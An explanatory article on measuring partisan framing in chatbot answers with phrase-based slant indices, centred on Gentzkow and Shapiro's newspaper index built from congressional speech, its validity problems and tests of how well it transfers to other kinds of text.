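# Measuring partisan framing in language model answers with phrase-based slant indices

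## What partisan framing is and how it can be measured

Partisan framing means presenting a subject in words, or with an emphasis, that favour one political party's view of it. Slant is a broader term for any tendency of a text or source to favour one political side, whatever the cause. Researchers often look for partisan framing in large bodies of text using a phrase-based slant index, a score computed from how often a text uses phrases that one party's legislators use more than the other's. Economists built an influential index of this kind in the 2000s to rank American newspapers. Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The index is cheap and needs no human readers. But it only counts phrases, and a text can contain a party's phrases for reasons that have little to do with framing.

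### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how the United States taxes inheritances. One answer reads: "The estate tax is a federal tax on the transfer of property at death. In 2001 about 50,500 estates owed it, $23.7 billion in all." Another answer is identical except that it begins "The death tax". Both answers are invented, but the figures come from *I was framed!*, a Tax Policy Center blog post on how wording affects opinion about taxes. Republican opponents of the tax promoted the name "death tax", while Democrats prefer "estate tax", which is also the name in law.

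These two answers cover the same topic, take no position on it, and differ only in word choice. Topic selection is which subjects a text discusses, and stance is the position it takes for or against a policy, person or party. An answer can be slanted in its word choice, topic selection or stance and neutral in the other two, as some more invented sentences show.

| Invented answer | Topic | Word choice | Stance | Likely phrase score |
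|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 50,500 estates owed the estate tax." | set by the question | Democratic, and legal usage | none | Democratic |
| "About 50,500 estates owed the death tax." | set by the question | Republican | none | Republican |
| "Congress should keep the death tax." | set by the question | Republican | Democratic | Republican |
| "Congress should repeal the estate tax." | set by the question | Democratic, and legal usage | Republican | Democratic |
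| "The budget debate covers national defense and government spending." | one Republicans stress | neutral | none | Republican |

The sentence in the last row uses "national defense" and "government spending", which are plain names for what they describe. But Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that Republicans in Congress use both phrases disproportionately. A phrase index would therefore count them as Republican, although the sentence has no partisan framing.

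Scholars of communication usually mean more by framing than vocabulary. In Robert Entman's definition, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a writer frames a subject by selecting certain parts of it and making them prominent, to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. By this definition, an answer could frame the inheritance tax without a single loaded phrase, by dwelling on family farms or on the concentration of wealth. *Talking Point based Ideological Discourse Analysis in News Events* (2025) describes the concept of framing as contested. A phrase count detects emphasis only when it affects word choice, which it often does. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020), which infers politicians' positions from their speech, gives the example that conservatives discussing abortion tend to use "life" and "unborn", while liberals tend to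 use "choice" and "body". The paper also describes political speech as noisy, since a word may have nothing to do with ideology or may change its signal with the context.

Some work on language models already measures content and style separately. *HierBias* (2026) describes a framework by Bang and colleagues that scores 11 open-source models on both, using topics such as reproductive rights and climate change.

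### Congress as a source of partisan language

Two parties dominate American politics, the Democrats on the left (Americans say "liberal") and the Republicans on the right ("conservative"). Members of both sit in the two chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Their speeches suit an index well because the text is public and the party of almost every speaker is known. The Congressional Record, the official record of what members say, has appeared daily since 1873 whenever Congress is in session, according to GovInfo's *Congressional Record*, a guide from the government's online document service. It is not quite a transcript, because members can insert words they never spoke and correct their remarks before printing. This probably matters little for a study of partisan vocabulary, since an edited speech still shows the language a member wanted on record.

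In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) compared the two parties' vocabularies in the Congressional Record from 1873 to 2016. They dropped very common words, reduced the rest to their stems and counted bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive words. Then they estimated the chance that an observer could correctly guess a speaker's party from one minute of speech, or about 33 of these phrases. That chance was 54% in 1873–75, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing, and still only 57% in 1989–90. By 2007–09 it had reached 73%.

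Most of that rise came from the parties using different phrases within the same topics, rather than from their discussing different topics. Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases by hand into 22 topics, then calculated how much an observer would learn about a speaker's party from the topic alone and from phrases within a single topic. Phrases within a topic, such as "tax relief" or "tax breaks", revealed much more. This is good evidence that the parties in Congress differ in how they frame subjects as well as in which subjects they discuss.

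A list of partisan phrases may include names of topics as well as frames. In the same study, the most Democratic phrases of 2015–16 include "climate change", "gun violence" and "Puerto Rico", and the most Republican include "al Qaeda" and "human trafficking". An answer about Puerto Rico can hardly avoid the name. Unlike a senator, who picks the subject of a speech, a chatbot usually answers on a subject the user picked. If its answers score as Democratic because users asked about gun violence, the score reflects the questions rather than the model's framing.

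Party is also a crude label, because it groups moderate Republicans with hard-line ones. A finer measure is DW-NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It gives each member of Congress a left–right score computed from roll-call votes, which record how each member voted. *About the project*, on the Voteview website that publishes the scores, explains that the procedure places legislators on a map so that those with similar voting records lie close together. The map's main dimension has run from liberal to conservative through most of American history. Scores lie roughly between −1 (liberal) and +1 (conservative). Lewis (2026), in *Polarization in Congress*, counts members between −0.25 and +0.25 as moderates.

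Voteview's *Data* notes that the standard version of the score assumes a member holds one fixed position for a whole career, so it will miss a change in the member's views. The score also reflects party influence on votes, not just members' beliefs, and *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* points out that formal research often prefers the more neutral term "ideal point" for that reason. The score is useful here because it uses no speeches, and so offers an outside check on a score built from words.

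### How a model comes to answer, and four ways to score the answer

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train on web documents to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A base model can only continue text, and tends not to follow instructions. Given a question about the estate tax, it may produce more questions. To make the model conversational, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on example answers written by human contractors. Often they add another round, in which people or other AI systems judge the model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the ones the judges prefer.

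A model could pick up political slant from its web text or from the judgements used in later training. Comparing a base model with its conversational successor can help separate the two, but Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, and incoherent text makes any lean appear weaker than it is.

Researchers have four main ways of scoring what comes out:

- A phrase index counts partisan phrases, meaning phrases that members of one party use much more often than members of the other.
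- Stance classification labels the position a text takes, using human coders, a trained model or a prompted language model.
- Readers' judgements come from showing people the answers and asking which side they favour.
- Questionnaires, or political orientation tests, make the model choose among fixed answers and place it on a political scale.

An AI grader is a language model prompted to score the political lean of another text, and it can measure framing as well as stance. The grader in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) receives a left-wing and a right-wing text as anchors, with instructions to look at framing and word choice. It then places the answer between them on a scale from 1 (strongly left) to 5 (strongly right). Questionnaires are the method furthest from ordinary use. The Political Compass Test, for instance, asks how strongly a model agrees with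 each of 62 statements, so it would not detect a model's habit of writing "death tax".

### What a good score has to do

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for too often taking a convenient statistic of a text and renaming it as a social concept. They focus on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, but the same problem applies to phrase counts. A score computed from a text will mix the concept of interest with the text's topic, style and length unless it is designed to separate them. Three of the checks they propose apply directly to slant scores. The score should separate texts of known leaning, agree with other measures of the same thing, and stay the same when only the topic, length or date changes. Slant scores also need a check that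 zero marks a meaningful centre, because people read them as left or right of one.

**Known leaning.** The AUC (area under the curve) is the usual summary of how well a score separates two groups. If higher scores mean more Republican, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican text scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Suppose two Republican texts score 3 and 1, and two Democratic texts score 2 and 0. The Republican text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small conversational model from Meta, and looked for a direction in its internal activity that separated the parties. The best direction had an AUC of 0.945, so the Republican tweet scored higher in about 94 or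 95 of every 100 pairs. However, an AUC doesn't show which differences between the texts the score is picking up. If one party tweets about the border and the other about guns, a score that detects only topic will do well.

The test also has to use texts that were not used to build the index. Members of Congress have so many phrases to choose from that one party will use many of them more often by chance, and Gentzkow and colleagues show that methods that ignore this greatly overstate how partisan speech is. An uncorrected estimate lost most of its apparent ability to identify party when they tested it on speakers whose speech had not been used to produce it.

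Agreement between a slant measure and another measure is usually reported as the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. It is positive when things that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Across all the sessions in their data, Gentzkow and colleagues found r = 0.537 between how Republican a member's speech was and the member's DW-NOMINATE score, so each accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. Most of that reflects the gap between the parties. With party held constant, r fell to 0.129, which accounts for under 2% of the remaining variation. Speech can therefore distinguish Republicans from Democrats fairly well and still be a poor guide to which Republicans are more conservative.

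A low r does not necessarily mean a score is invalid, since two measures may track different things. Legislators vote partly to pass bills and speak partly to persuade, so we should expect some difference between their votes and their speech. Disagreement is a bigger concern when two instruments claim to measure the same thing. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study of seven chatbots by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that Elon Musk's Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test but came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz.

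**Independence from topic, length and date.** Length matters because a short text contains few countable phrases, so a single use of "gun violence" may determine its score. The correlation of 0.537 rises to 0.685 when the sample includes only members who averaged at least 1,000 phrases a session. Dates matter because a phrase's party association can change. "American people" was among the ten most Democratic phrases of 2007–08 and the most Republican phrase of 2015–16, so an index built on the wrong years could assign a phrase to the wrong party.

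Questionnaires have their own measurement problems. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight models under 300 configurations and in 14 languages. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results considerably.

Li and colleagues suggest correcting for topic by having a language model rewrite the text to remove its slant but keep its subject, then taking the difference between the two versions' scores. For a text about the inheritance tax, this would cancel whatever the subject itself contributes to the score, but someone would still have to decide what the neutral version calls the tax.

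A slant score also needs **a meaningful zero**, a point that represents no slant. Neither r nor AUC can test for this, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither of them. A score can therefore pass the tests of separation and agreement and still have its centre in the wrong place. Studies often assume the centre without testing it. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), a study of the forum site Reddit, labels authors liberal-leaning if their average phrase score is below 0 and conservative-leaning if it is above. But if Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "marine corps", ordinary prose will score as Democratic even when it has no slant. Rozado raises this possibility about his own results but does not resolve it.

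A measure of political slant may have no correct zero point. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from neutrality, which nobody has defined well. They instead compared 31 models with legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. The models' small overall lean was the net result of extreme views on separate topics that pointed in opposite directions, so a model can average near the centre while being moderate on almost no topic.

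## The newspaper index built from the 2005 Congressional Record

The best-known phrase-based slant index was built to study the newspaper business. American regulators had long limited how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own, partly on the theory that owners shape the politics of the news. Testing that theory required slant scores for hundreds of newspapers, but most earlier researchers had coded articles by hand and scored only a few papers. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) scored 433 English-language dailies, which together had 74% of US daily circulation. They treated each newspaper as if it were a member of Congress and used its language to estimate how Republican its district would be.

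Puglisi and Snyder (2015) divide ways of measuring media bias into three approaches and place this method in the one that compares outlets with politicians. They list measuring how heavily outlets cover particular topics, such as one party's scandals, as a separate approach. In practice a phrase index does some of both, because many of its phrases name topics.

### Choosing the phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro started from what members of the House and Senate said on the floor in 2005. They removed speech by presiding officers, block quotations and material members had inserted from elsewhere. They then removed common words and word endings, so "war on terror", "war against terror" and "wars on terror" all became "war terror". They counted phrases of two and three words. In an earlier version of *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) explain that most single words occurred in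 too many contexts to be informative, while phrases of four or more words added little precision.

The Congressional Record contains millions of phrases, far too many to look up in newspaper archives, so they needed a short list. For each phrase they computed Pearson's chi-square statistic, which measures how far the parties' use of the phrase departs from equal use:

χ² = (R·d − D·r)² ÷ [(R + D)(R + r)(D + d)(r + d)]

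Here R and D are the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and r and d are the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. If both parties devote the same fraction of their speech to the phrase, R·d equals D·r and the statistic is zero. The textbook formula also multiplies by the total number of phrases, but that total is the same for every phrase of a given length, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

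If the two parties speak about the same amount and a phrase is a tiny part of what they say, the textbook version of the statistic is roughly (R − D)² ÷ (R + D), where R and D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic uses. In 2005 Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and Democrats said it 35 times, which gives 330² ÷ 400, or about 272. Republicans said "estate tax" 46 times and Democrats 195 times, which gives about 92. A phrase that one Republican used once and no Democrat used gets 1. Gentzkow and Shapiro rejected ranking phrases by the ratio of Republican to Democratic uses because it would have put that last phrase at the top of the list.

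The statistic also increases with how often a phrase is used. By the same arithmetic, a phrase with 20 Republican uses and 10 Democratic ones scores about 3, while a phrase with 2,000 and 1,000 scores about 333, although Republicans used both twice as often as Democrats did. The top-ranked phrases therefore tend to be about whatever Congress discussed most that year.

A partisan phrase can't be used to score newspapers if they never print it. Before ranking phrases, Gentzkow and Shapiro kept only two-word phrases that appeared in at least 200 and at most 15,000 newspaper headlines between 2000 and 2005, and three-word phrases that appeared in at least 5 and at most 1,000. They also dropped any phrase that occurred in the text of more than 400,000 articles. The lower limits remove procedural phrases such as "yield the remainder of my time", and the upper limits remove everyday phrases such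 as "third quarter". From the remaining phrases, they selected the 500 two-word phrases and the 500 three-word phrases with the highest chi-square values. They call the cutoffs arbitrary, but report in the *Supplement to "What Drives Media Slant?"* (2010) that their main results hold with tighter ones.

Some of the phrases are deliberate frames. In 2005 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to say "personal accounts", and never "private accounts", when discussing President George W. Bush's plan to reform Social Security, the public pension system. "Private accounts" is first on the Democratic list, and "personal accounts" ranks high on the Republican one. But many of the top 150 phrases that the supplement prints for each party are not frames in any ordinary sense. The table below sorts a few of them into rough groups.

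| | Democratic phrases | Republican phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Rival names for similar things | private accounts, tax breaks, war in Iraq | personal accounts, tax relief, global war on terror |
| Names of subjects | minimum wage, credit card, Rosa Parks, Little Rock Nine | stem cell, natural gas, boy scouts, Grand Ole Opry |
| Talk about Congress itself | Republican leader, House Republicans | Democratic leader, Budget Committee |

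As the bottom row shows, each party talks a good deal about the other's leaders, so a newspaper that often mentions the "Democratic leader" will look more Republican.

### From phrase counts to a score

The chi-square step uses only the speaker's party. To place newspapers on a scale, Gentzkow and Shapiro also needed an ideology score for each legislator. They used the share of the 2004 two-party presidential vote that Bush, the Republican, won in the legislator's district or state. A legislator from a district where Bush won 60% of that vote gets an ideology score of 0.60.

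Next they worked out how each legislator's uses of the 1,000 phrases divided among them. If a senator used listed phrases 200 times and "death tax" accounted for 10 of those, its share is 0.05. Taking one phrase at a time, they then fitted a straight line across all the legislators:

share of the phrase = a + b × Bush vote share

Each phrase has its own intercept a and slope b. The slope is positive if members from Republican districts use the phrase more, negative if members from Democratic districts use it more, and near zero if its use has little to do with the district's politics.

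For a newspaper the problem runs the other way, since the researcher can count its phrases but does not know its politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for the position on the Bush scale at which the 1,000 lines, taken together, come closest to the newspaper's actual phrase shares. Minimising the squared errors gives a short formula:

ŷ = Σ b(f − a) ÷ Σ b²

Here ŷ is the newspaper's slant score, f is a phrase's share of the newspaper's uses of all 1,000 phrases, and the sums run over those phrases. The steeper a phrase's slope, the more it moves the score. *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (Taddy, 2010) shows that this amounts to adding up phrase frequencies, each weighted by its correlation with the vote share. The procedure is the first step of partial least squares, a standard way of making predictions from many related variables.

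The score does not measure how often a text uses partisan language, because f is a share of the listed phrases and not of all words. A newspaper that uses the listed phrases 50 times in a year can score as far from the centre as one that uses them 50,000 times, but with much less evidence behind its score. A text with none of the phrases has no score, rather than a neutral one.

The formula gives the right answer on average only under a condition that Gentzkow and Shapiro state. Suppose a newspaper's true position is y, and its share of each phrase equals a + b·y + e, where e stands for everything besides politics that affects how often the paper uses the phrase. Putting this into the formula gives

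ŷ = y + Σ b·e ÷ Σ b²

The last term averages out to zero if these other influences are unrelated to the party slopes of the phrases. This condition can fail for a newspaper in a gas-producing area, which will print "natural gas" more often than its politics would predict. The phrase has a Republican slope, so the paper's score will be too high unless some Democratic topic offsets the effect.

### Two phrases and two newspapers

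Gentzkow and Shapiro illustrate the idea by comparing the *Washington Post*, which has a liberal reputation, with the *Washington Times*, which has a conservative one. In 2005 the *Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the *Times* used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often as "death tax".

An index built from these two phrases alone is small enough to work out by hand. It drastically simplifies the real index by treating each party as a single speaker, at −1 for the Democrats and +1 for the Republicans. The real index uses hundreds of legislators, each with a Bush vote share.

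Republicans used one phrase or the other 411 times and chose "death tax" in 88.8% of cases. Democrats used them 230 times and chose "death tax" in 15.2%. The line through those two points has an intercept of 0.520, halfway between the parties, and a slope of 0.368, which is half the gap. For "estate tax" the intercept is 0.480 and the slope is −0.368. With only two phrases, whose shares must add up to one, the formula reduces to

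score = (share of "death tax" − 0.520) ÷ 0.368

The *Post* printed "death tax" once for every 13.7 uses of "estate tax", so "death tax" made up 1 ÷ 14.7, or 6.8%, of the combined uses. Its score is (0.068 − 0.520) ÷ 0.368, or −1.23. The *Times*'s share is 1 ÷ 2.3, or 43.5%, and its score is −0.23.

| Speaker or newspaper | Share of "death tax" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A paper that only writes "estate tax" | 0% | −1.41 |
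| *Washington Post* | 6.8% | −1.23 |
| Democrats in Congress | 15.2% | −1.00 |
| *Washington Times* | 43.5% | −0.23 |
| A paper that uses both equally | 50% | −0.05 |
| Republicans in Congress | 88.8% | +1.00 |
| A paper that only writes "death tax" | 100% | +1.30 |

The two newspapers are in the order their reputations suggest, but their positions are harder to interpret. The *Post* scores to the left of the Democrats in Congress, and the *Times*, a conservative newspaper, scores on the Democratic side of zero. A newspaper that used only the tax's legal name would score −1.41, the most Democratic score possible. To score zero, a newspaper would have to write "death tax" 52% of the time, and it is hard to see why an impartial editor would aim for that.

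Zero falls at 52% because that is halfway between the two parties' rates of saying "death tax", and parties change their wording for their own reasons. Republican staff trained members to say "death tax" because, as one staffer put it, it "sounds like it hits everyone". If the training had worked perfectly and no Republican had ever said "estate tax", the midpoint would have been 57.6%. The score of the *Times* would then have been −0.33 instead of −0.23, even with the same wording in the paper.

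The full index has no neutral point either. Its units are Bush vote shares, so a score of 0.5 means that a newspaper's language resembles that of a member from an evenly divided district, and that member's language may itself be biased. The average newspaper scored 0.473, and in the 2006 version Gentzkow and Shapiro describe the average newspaper's language as similar to that of a left-of-centre member of Congress. The Democratic list includes everyday phrases such as "credit card" and "senior citizens", so this result doesn't prove that the press is liberal. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index can compare newspapers with one another but not with "true" or "unbiased" reporting.

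### How well the scores agree with other evidence

Gentzkow and Shapiro first tried the formula on the legislators, whose districts' votes were known. The correlation between the estimated and actual vote shares was 0.61, so the vote accounts for 37% of the variation in the scores, and the remaining 63% is what they call noise. If the proportion is the same for newspapers, about 63% of the variation in their slant is probably noise too.

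Another part of the study supports the estimate that 63% of the variation in slant is noise. Random error in a score makes its relation to anything else look weaker than it is. With that much noise, the measured effect of slant on who buys a newspaper should be about 37% of the real effect, and correcting for the noise should multiply it by about 2.7. When Gentzkow and Shapiro made such a correction, using the politics of each paper's home market to predict its slant, the estimated effect became 2.6 times as large.

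There are still reasons to treat the 63% as a rough figure. The correlation of 0.61 was measured on the same speeches used to choose the phrases and estimate the slopes, so it probably overstates the index's accuracy. On the other hand, some of the noise may arise because the method is so simple. Taddy fitted a more elaborate model to the same 1,000 phrases from 529 legislators and accounted for half of the variation in the Bush vote, though he also measured this on the speeches he had used to fit the model. When he used the phrases to guess each legislator's party, he got 45 of the 529 wrong. His analysis failed badly for Chaka Fattah, for example, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had used the listed phrases only twice all year.

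The Bush vote is also an imperfect measure of a legislator's beliefs, and any mismatch between members and their voters adds to the apparent noise. The supplement repeats the analysis with two measures based on roll-call votes. One is a rating by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, and the other is closely related to DW-NOMINATE. The main results about readers and owners hold with both.

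The newspaper counts also contain errors. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched two commercial archives, and for the 125 newspapers that appear in both, the phrase counts from the two archives correlated at 0.85. They tried to exclude opinion pieces and Associated Press stories, then audited seven phrases to check the results. About 71% of the hits were the newspaper's own news stories, and 22% were clearly or possibly opinion. One hit in ten was inside a quotation. "Death tax", the study's own illustration, had the highest rates of both opinion and quotation, with 51% of its hits clearly or possibly opinion and 36% in quotations. The index counts the phrase even when a reporter quotes a senator attacking the "death tax" without adopting the senator's frame.

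Gentzkow and Shapiro checked the index against ratings from Mondo Times, a media directory whose users scored newspapers from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative). The correlation was 0.40, so the two measures share about 16% of their variation. This figure covers only newspapers with at least two raters and at least 25,000 mentions of the 1,000 phrases in 2005, compared with roughly 13,000 mentions for the average newspaper. The reported p-value of 0.0114 implies that about 40 newspapers qualified. In the 2006 version, which set no minimum number of mentions, the correlation across 101 newspapers was 0.20.

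Part of the gap between the two figures probably comes from the extra text. The ratings are weak evidence because most papers had only a few raters, who judged the opinion pages as well as the news. Even so, a correlation of 0.40 is modest for newspapers with tens of thousands of phrase mentions, and a single chatbot answer might contain two or three.

In an earlier index, from 2005, Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo scored 20 news outlets by the think tanks they cited, using citations in Congress to place each think tank politically. Both indices place the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post* close together on the liberal side, and the *Washington Times* well to their right. They differ sharply on the *Wall Street Journal*, which Groseclose and Milyo found to be the most liberal newspaper in their sample and Gentzkow and Shapiro found fairly right-leaning. The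 difference must come from what each method counts, or from the text and years it covers, rather than from the choice of benchmark, since both methods compare news text with the speech of politicians.

More recent work suggests that counting phrases detects some, but not all, of what readers see as slant. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) used political articles from 2013 that paid online workers had rated for how favourable they were to each party. They scored the articles with a phrase-based classifier and with RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained to predict which party's politicians shared an article on Twitter. Both sets of scores correlated positively with the human ratings, RoBERTa's more strongly. The study tests the 2010 index only indirectly, because Boxell and colleagues trained their phrase classifier on news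 articles rather than speeches. Other researchers have tested how well congressional phrases carry over to opinion sites and television.

### The Chicago Defender

Gentzkow and Shapiro left out one newspaper that was in their archives, the *Chicago Defender*, which had a mainly Black readership. Its slant was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large share of its hits came from the phrase "African American", which in Congress is a strong sign of a liberal speaker.

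Under the formula, one phrase could produce this result. "African American" has a Democratic slope, and the *Defender* printed it far more often than politics alone would predict, so b·e for that phrase was a large negative number that nothing offset. The scale also has no lower bound. One standard deviation among newspapers is about 0.04 on the Bush scale, so 13 of them come to about 0.52, and subtracting that from the average of 0.473 gives a number slightly below zero. Taken literally, the *Defender* wrote like a member of Congress whose district gave Bush a negative share of the vote, which is impossible.

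The phrase is a marker of liberal politics in Congress because of who uses it there. Taddy found that language about racial identity, including "black caucus", was associated with the left wing of the Democratic party. In a newspaper for Black readers, the same phrase may describe the people in almost any story, whether about a school, a business or a church, so its frequency is weak evidence of how the paper frames politics.

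Dropping the *Defender* was reasonable, since a single point so far out could have distorted every later calculation. But the same problem can occur on a smaller scale with newspapers that stayed in the sample. A Nashville paper that covers the Grand Ole Opry, the city's country music show, uses a Republican phrase in doing so, and a paper near a national forest uses another. Neither would stand out as an outlier. Readers can look for such cases in *Political Slant of United States Daily Newspapers, 2005* (2009), where the researchers published the phrase counts for every newspaper and every member of Congress. That collection lists 434 newspapers, one more than the study's 433, and the extra one is presumably the *Defender*.

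Whether such cases count as errors depends on what the index is for. In the 2006 version, Gentzkow and Shapiro define slant broadly, as any difference in news content that would tend to raise a reader's support for one side. An editor who runs many stories on illegal immigration is slanting the news by that definition, even if every sentence is worded fairly. Gentzkow and Shapiro also assume that politicians choose persuasive language, so a newspaper that uses the same language will tend to persuade its readers in the same direction. That assumption is plausible for "death tax" but much less so for "Grand Ole Opry".

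### Readers, owners and journalists

Gentzkow and Shapiro used the index to test whether newspapers slant the news to suit their readers or their owners. Their evidence pointed to readers. Within the same metropolitan area, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in zip codes where a larger share of political donations went to Republicans. Papers in more Republican markets also had a more Republican slant, with scores about 0.015 higher where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher. Differences among readers accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, while differences among owners accounted for about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average paper's score of 0.473 was also close to 0.460, the score they estimated would maximize its profit. This last comparison avoids the problem of the missing neutral point because it measures how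 far newspapers are from the most profitable slant rather than from the truth.

Boxell and colleagues later estimated how much journalists contribute to an outlet's slant, using RoBERTa scores for more than 9 million articles from 2013 to 2018. When journalists moved to a new paper, the slant of their articles shifted by 77% of the difference between the two papers' averages. Some slant therefore stayed with the journalist, and Boxell and colleagues attribute 14% of the variation in average slant between outlets to journalists. They note that this is similar to the 20% for readers in the 2010 study, although the two figures come from different measures and years.

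Local topics could account for some of the link between readers and slant. Republican areas may simply have more news about forests and gas, and Democratic areas more about gun violence and poverty. Gentzkow and Shapiro recognized that regional patterns of speech and news could distort the scores. When they compared papers only with others in the same state, readers still accounted for 22% of the variation, but that comparison does not rule out differences between a city and the countryside around it. A test they ran for another purpose is a better check. They scored only stories written by newspapers' Washington bureaus, which should contain less local news. The slant of these stories also followed the politics of the paper's home market, with a slope statistically indistinguishable from the one for all news. The test is weak because many papers had no Washington bureau, but it suggests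 that local subject matter is not the whole explanation.

A single score for a year of news can also hide slant on particular issues. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of the 1996 Telecommunications Act. According to a study by Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman, newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the Act covered it more favourably. An index that averages across 1,000 phrases and every political subject would be unlikely to detect that slant, however strong it was.

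## Tests of congressional phrases on opinion sites and television news

Gentzkow and Shapiro's scores correlated at only 0.40 with readers' ratings, even with a year of news from each paper. A chatbot answer is far shorter and comes from neither a politician nor a newsroom. Later studies have measured how much accuracy a phrase score loses on other kinds of writing, and on single texts instead of whole outlets.

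### Speeches, opinion sites and political wikis

Yan, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, tested whether a model that recognises party in one kind of text can recognise it in another. They used three collections:

- about 212,000 passages from the Congressional Record of 2005 to 2014, each by one speaker and labelled with that speaker's party
- about 20,000 articles from Salon, a liberal website, and Townhall, a conservative one
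- articles on American politics from Conservapedia, an online encyclopedia with a conservative viewpoint, and RationalWiki, which liberals created in response to it

They counted the bigrams in each text, gave extra weight to bigrams that few texts contain, and fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a text is Republican. They always trained and tested on texts from the same year. They also tried an adaptation technique that deletes some phrases from each text and learns to predict them from the rest. This technique needs no party labels, so it can train on both collections at once and may find patterns they share.

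The table gives the AUC for each combination, where 0.5 is chance. Ranges cover the results with and without the adaptation technique.

| Trained on | Tested on speeches | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches in Congress | 0.83 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59–0.60 | 0.92 | 0.51–0.52 |
| The wikis | 0.50–0.53 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.85 |

The model trained on speeches correctly ranks a Townhall article against a Salon article about two times in three. That is enough to tell the two sites apart over thousands of articles, but it is weak evidence about any one article. On the wikis, the same model does no better than chance, possibly because RationalWiki often repeats conservative phrases when rebutting conservative claims. This suggests the model may also do poorly on chatbot answers, which usually read more like encyclopedia entries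 than floor speeches.

To find out why the models transferred so badly, Yan and colleagues added speeches to the training data for the Salon and Townhall model. The speeches never helped, and they made the model less accurate once it had labels for at least 10% of the articles. They should have done no harm if each side used the same language everywhere. Keeping only bigrams common in both collections lowered accuracy further. Yan and colleagues conclude that the language separating Townhall from Salon differs from the language separating Republicans from Democrats in Congress. The imbalance between the collections probably contributed too, since there were about ten speeches for every article and a model with a single set of phrase weights will mostly fit the more numerous texts.

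### Differences between topics

Yan and colleagues then sorted the speeches and articles into 40 topics, using software that groups words that tend to occur together, and trained a separate model for each topic. In the working-paper version of *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, models trained on speeches and tested on Salon and Townhall had an AUC of 0.736 across all 40 topics. The AUC was 0.817 for the five topics on which party was easiest to predict within Congress, and about 0.65 for the hardest. This ranking of topics used only the speeches, so a researcher could choose promising topics without labelling any of the new texts.

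The best topics included economic policy, health insurance, climate change, and the Middle East. The worst included parliamentary procedure, the media, and one that mixed abortion with other matters.

Phrase scores carried over from Congress probably detect some partisan framing, not only topic selection. Models that compare texts on the same topic gain little from differences in what the two sides choose to discuss, yet they did better than the single model for all topics. But the topics are broad. The climate topic includes "oil company", "nuclear power" and "renewable energy", so a column on nuclear power and a column on wind farms would count as the same topic. "Planned Parenthood", the name of an organisation that provides abortions, appears in one of the five best topics and one of the five worst.

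Models trained on congressional text worked better on the opinion sites than models trained on the sites worked on congressional text. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to phrases moving from Congress to the sites. They found three-word phrases that were new in a given year and appeared in both collections, then compared the dates of first use, excluding days when Congress was in recess. The phrases appeared in Congress an average of 8.1 days before they appeared on the sites (median 6 days).

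This evidence is weaker than it looks because the collection of speeches was much larger, and a phrase had to occur at least five times in Congress but only twice on the sites. A phrase that politicians and columnists took up on the same day would tend to appear first in the larger collection. The lags also had a standard deviation of about 23 days, so many phrases appeared on the sites first.

### Party without degree

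The same researchers asked whether a text score can show how liberal or conservative someone is, as well as which party they belong to. They combined all the speeches of each of 401 House members in 2013–14, and all the press releases of each of 202 members. With this much text per person, a model trained on speeches predicted party easily, with an AUC of 0.94 on the speeches of members it had not seen and 0.99 on press releases. A model trained on congressional speeches can evidently be used on another kind of text with almost no loss in performance when politicians or their staff write both and there is plenty of text.

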